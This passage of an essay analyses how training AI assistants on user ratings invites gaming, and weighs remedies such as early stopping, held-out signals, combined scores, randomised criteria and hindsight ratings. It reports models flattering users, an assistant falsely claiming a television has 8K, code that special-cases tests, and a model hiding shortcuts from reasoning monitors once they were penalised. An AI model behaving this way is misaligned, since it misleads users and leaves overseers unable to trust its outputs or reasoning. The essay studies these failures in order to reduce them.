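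In a simple version of the argument, a rating equals an answer's value plus $s$ times its flattery, where value and flattery vary independently with a variance of 1. The weight on the rating that best predicts value is $1/(1+s^2)$, so one more unit of flattery raises the reward by $s/(1+s^2)$. If a repair cuts $s$ from 2 to 1, the company raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.5, and the reward for flattery rises from 0.4 to 0.5. With the old weight, it would have fallen to 0.2. Gans and Kominers find that a repair increases the reward for gaming only when the part of the metric that people can game accounts for most of the metric's variation, and never when evaluations assign a fixed number of places by rank.

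### Stopping early and setting a threshold

Developers can also limit how far the model moves, either with a penalty on change or by stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the two worked in much the same way, and both depended on knowing when to stop. Their formula for reinforcement learning suggests which mistake is worse. If training stops at $c$ times the best distance from the starting model, the share of the maximum gain that remains is

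$$c\,(1-\ln c)$$

A developer who stops at half the best distance keeps 85% of the gain, while one who goes twice the best distance keeps only 61%. At 2.7 times the best distance, the whole gain is lost. A developer who is unsure of the best distance should therefore stop early rather than late. These percentages come from curves that researchers fitted using a model in place of human raters, so the exact values may not carry over to people.

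The reward model's score can't show when to stop training, because it keeps rising after real value has begun to fall. The developer needs another measure, such as expert audits of versions saved during training.

Han and colleagues also proposed counting predicted hearts in training only if an answer's helpfulness score meets a threshold. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and hearts a weight of 0.3, and a user sends an unclear message. A clarifying question scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for hearts, for a total of 0.59. A cheerful goodbye scores 0.5 and 0.9, for a higher total of 0.62. With a helpfulness threshold of 0.7, the goodbye gets no credit for hearts and its total falls to 0.35.

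Above the threshold, the incentive to earn hearts remains. An answer that scores 0.72 for helpfulness and 0.9 for hearts still beats one that scores 0.95 and 0.3. The method also fails if the helpfulness score rewards flattery. Meta did not test the threshold, so the case for it rests on reasoning alone.

### Held-out signals

A held-out signal is a measure that a company monitors but keeps out of training and model selection. Because nothing in training rewards the model for raising it, the measure can show when the model is exploiting the signals used in training.

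*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which training used a measure of this kind. Developers can read a model's written reasoning to check whether it takes shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. The case doesn't involve user ratings, but the reasoning became less informative for the same reason that ratings do. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

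Most companies will also want to use their best measure to decide which model to release. Doing so still optimizes against the measure, but more slowly than training on it, because a release decision passes much less information from the measure to the model. A choice among four candidates conveys at most two bits, so five such choices in a year convey at most ten. A dataset like Meta's, with a million labels of which a tenth are positive, can convey up to about 470,000 bits.

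A few bits can still do harm if the candidates already differ in how much they exploit the signal. Suppose a company runs five rounds of selection, each time keeping the candidate with the highest held-out score out of four and building the next four from it. Among each round's candidates, value and the score's error both have a variance of 1. After five rounds, the score has risen by 7.3 points on average, but value has risen by only 3.65. The other half of the apparent progress is error that the company selected for, including any flattery that raises the score.

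Engineers can make a held-out signal less informative, even without a formal rule for using it, if they see it fall and keep adjusting the model until it recovers. One remedy is for the company to keep two held-out measures, using the first to choose releases and checking the second only a few times a year, with fresh prompts and new judges. If the first kept rising while the second stayed flat, the company would need to replace the first.

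### Combining signals into one score

A decision-maker may find it hard to keep giving ratings a low weight once they become informative again. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies a possible remedy, in which an intermediary combines several measures that people can manipulate, using fixed weights, and passes on only the total. The decision-maker then can't raise the weight on one measure, because they can't work out the individual measures from the total.

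Suppose a company judges answers by an expert audit that nobody can game and by a user rating. Quality has a variance of 1. The audit has random error with a variance of 1, while the rating would match quality perfectly if nobody gamed it, but gaming ability has a variance of 9. Ball's equations then give these weights and losses:

| Arrangement | Weight on audit | Weight on rating | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
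| Audit alone | 0.50 | – | 0.500 |
| Decision-makers see both measures | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 |
| Decision-makers see only the combined score | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.318 |
| Decision-makers commit to fixed weights | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.314 |

The combined score gives the rating less weight than the data would justify and the audit more. An analyst who could see both measures would change the weights to 0.29 for the audit and 0.41 for the rating, which would bring the gaming back. In this example, hiding the separate measures achieves about four-fifths of what full commitment would.

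The benefit disappears if there is only one measure, since anyone can work backwards from the score to that measure. The benefit can also be very small, as in Ball's main example, which has two equally accurate measures. Even when gaming ability varies twice as much on one as on the other, the most the example allows, the combined score reduces the loss by well under 1%.

Within a company, one team could keep the ratings and audits and give only the combined score to the people who decide on launches. But those people would then lack information they need. A launch committee that had seen only one number for the GPT-4o update would not have known that users liked it but expert testers felt it was off.

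### Secret and random criteria

Examiners keep questions secret so that students study the whole syllabus, and Jeremy Bentham recommended the same for civil service tests in 1830. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a worker who has two tasks and knows which is easier, while the employer does not. If the worker knows the pay for each task in advance, they concentrate on the easier one. If the employer instead decides at random which task will pay more, a worker who dislikes risk will put effort into both.

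Random pay is risky for the worker, and the employer has to compensate for that risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private information, if the worker is too tolerant of risk to spread effort across both tasks, or if the tasks aren't complementary enough for the employer to need both.

The condition about risk is a problem for AI training, which normally maximises average reward. Suppose a developer tosses a coin for each batch of coding answers to decide whether to reward user ratings or test results. Flattery adds 3 points to the rating only, writing code that special-cases the tests adds 3 to the test result only, and a real improvement adds 1 to each. Either trick earns 1.5 points on average and the improvement earns 1, so training still favours the tricks despite the coin toss.

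The developer could imitate risk aversion by rewarding each answer with the lower of its two scores. Each trick alone would then earn 0, and the improvement would still earn 1. But an answer that used both tricks would earn 3, so this works only if the tricks are hard to combine.

Secrecy may influence companies that compete on a leaderboard more, since a company might well not want to risk optimising for the wrong thing. Ball considers the effect on accuracy unclear. If secrecy reduces every company's gain from gaming by the same amount, the ranking becomes more accurate. But if some companies guess the hidden criteria better than others, companies will differ more in how much they game the criteria, and the ranking will become less accurate.

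Randomness can also improve pass-or-fail rules. In *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), Braverman and Garg show that random decisions can be more accurate and waste less effort. Suppose applicants need a score of 10 to win a prize worth $100, and each extra point costs $25 in effort. Everyone with a natural score between 6 and 10 has a reason to game the test. If the chance of winning instead rises steadily from 0 at a score of 7.5 to 100% at 12.5, each extra point is worth only $20, less than it costs. Nobody then games the test, though 30% of applicants with a score of 9 win and 30% of those with a score of 11 lose.

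A developer can get the same benefit in training without a lottery by letting the reward rise gradually, because the model responds to average reward. For the helpfulness threshold, the developer would phase in the credit for hearts over a range of scores instead of granting it all at 0.7.

### Ratings given after the outcome

Feedback may be harder to exploit if users give it after they know the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping assistant. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant knows which of three models have it. If the assistant falsely says that a model has 8K, the customer will be satisfied until the television arrives.

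The researchers trained two copies of Llama-3-8B on feedback from simulated customers. One set of customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, and the other rated it after learning whether their purchase met their needs. The researchers then had 200 people each use one of the two assistants and rate it both before and after learning the outcome. They measured true utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

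| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have shown no real difference between the two assistants, although one left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the assistant trained on hindsight, but not for the other. Changing when raters gave feedback in training seems to have kept even immediate ratings informative.

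A language model can also simulate the outcome, which avoids waiting for the real one. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation can help even if it contains mistakes, as long as the simulating model isn't shown what the assistant told the customer. The assistant then can't make a television perform better in the simulation by exaggerating its quality. But it could still steer people towards decisions that the simulation wrongly predicts will go well. If the simulation overrated extended warranties, for example, training would favour recommending them.

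Hindsight also fails when part of the outcome stays hidden. People in the study who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not have learned that the assistant had talked them out of a suitable product. Shopping is also an easy case, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Someone who followed advice to leave a job will never see what would have happened if they had stayed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations would need more elaborate simulations.

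### Surviving edits, renewals and returning users

Some behaviour is informative because the user bears the consequences of a mistake. A programmer who keeps a broken function, for example, will have to deal with the bug. But keeping code is less informative when the user can't judge it. Someone who lets an agent write a whole program may keep bad code because they don't know how to replace it.

Renewing a subscription costs the user money, but it is weak evidence of how good any particular answer was. Suppose a subscriber sends 300 messages a month and the answers matter equally to the decision to renew. Even if nothing else affected that decision, the quality of one answer would explain at most about 1/300 of the variation in renewals. Price, habit and forgetting to cancel also affect renewal, so the actual share is smaller. Meta's researchers had a similar difficulty, and Han and colleagues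 warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than reactions to a message.

Retention can also reward dependence. Suppose one assistant teaches people to write their own spreadsheet formulas, and 40 of every 100 users then cancel because they no longer need it. Another only supplies the formulas and loses 20 of every 100. The second assistant has better retention, even if many of its users would rather have learned. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that emotional dependence could have the same effect, since a month with a warm assistant increased people's interest in AI companionship even though they found conversations with it less appealing. To distinguish satisfied users from dependent ones, a company could ask people who leave whether they got what they came for. It could also offer to pay some current users to take a break, then ask whether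 they want to return.

Slow signals also arrive too late for fast training. Cursor could release a retrained model every five hours, so by the time it knew which edits had survived for a week, the model that made them could be more than 30 versions old. Slow signals are better suited to checking the fast ones. If thumbs-up ratings stop predicting which code survives, the company has a reason to give the ratings less weight.

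### Why competition makes restraint difficult

Competition pushes decision-makers towards the fixed point, as it does with banks that use credit scores. Frankel and Kartik infer that more competition among colleges will also make admissions less accurate, because one college that relied less on a shared test would hardly change how students prepare.

Customers who follow a shared leaderboard are in the same position as the colleges, because one customer who distrusts its scores doesn't change how companies tune their models. But in training, an assistant adapts mainly to its own developer's reward, so a developer that gives ratings less weight keeps its own ratings informative, whatever its rivals do.

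For training, the pressure comes from users instead. Suppose two companies have 50 users each and earn $1 from each user. A company that flatters its users takes five from a rival that doesn't, but loses $2 because some users trust it less. If only one company flatters, it earns $53 and the other earns $45. If both flatter, each earns $48, and if neither does, each earns $50. Each company earns more by flattering whatever the other does, so both flatter and earn less than if neither had.

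The result depends on how soon users notice. If the loss of trust cost more than $5, neither company would flatter users and they wouldn't need an agreement. A loss that large is more likely with broken code than with flattery, which users may never notice.

The evidence on how many users an honest assistant would lose is mixed. In the hindsight experiment, people rated the more honest assistant almost as highly as the less honest one right after the conversation, but each person used only one of them, so nobody had to choose. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o brought users back more often, which suggests that an honest assistant would lose some users.

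The benefit of using the best weight instead of the fixed point also varies. In Frankel and Kartik's simplest example, moving from the best weight to the fixed point increases the loss by only a tenth. But the difference can be much larger when those with the lowest quality game the most. In an extreme case, the fixed point is about as bad as ignoring the data, while the best committed weight gives almost perfect decisions. Assistants may be closer to this case than to the simple one, because flattery is most useful when an assistant has no good answer.

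### Shared rules and outside evaluators

If companies can't hold back individually, a shared rule could commit them to it. Frankel and Kartik mention government intervention, or collusion between the decision-makers, as possible ways to reach the better weight. Collusion is an awkward remedy because rivals could use an agreement to hold back as cover for an agreement to compete less.

A rule that capped the weight on user ratings would be easy to evade. The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the score, so a company limited to a weight of 0.1 could double its predicted ratings and get the effect of 0.2. The company could also reward something closely related to ratings, such as a cheerful tone. A regulator would do better to set requirements for the finished model. For example, it could require a company to publish a blind expert comparison of the new and old versions alongside the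 change in user ratings, which would help expose exploitation regardless of the weights the company used.

An outside evaluator could run these comparisons and combine them into a score. Ball's model of such an intermediary is based on FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO has about 90% of its market, and many government-backed mortgages require its score, so lenders can't easily switch to a score that uses the data more aggressively. Nothing comparable keeps people from switching between AI evaluators, and Ball leaves open whether competing intermediaries could preserve any of the benefit. If an evaluator hid the components of its score, people would also have to trust it, which is hard when it earns money from the companies it ranks, as Arena does.

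An outside score also cannot stop a company from giving ratings more weight in its own training, but it can reduce what the company gains by doing so. In the example of the two rivals, flattery is profitable because it attracts five users. If published audits persuaded four of them to stay where they were, a company that flattered would gain $1 from the remaining user and lose $2 in trust, so it would do better to hold back even without a rule.
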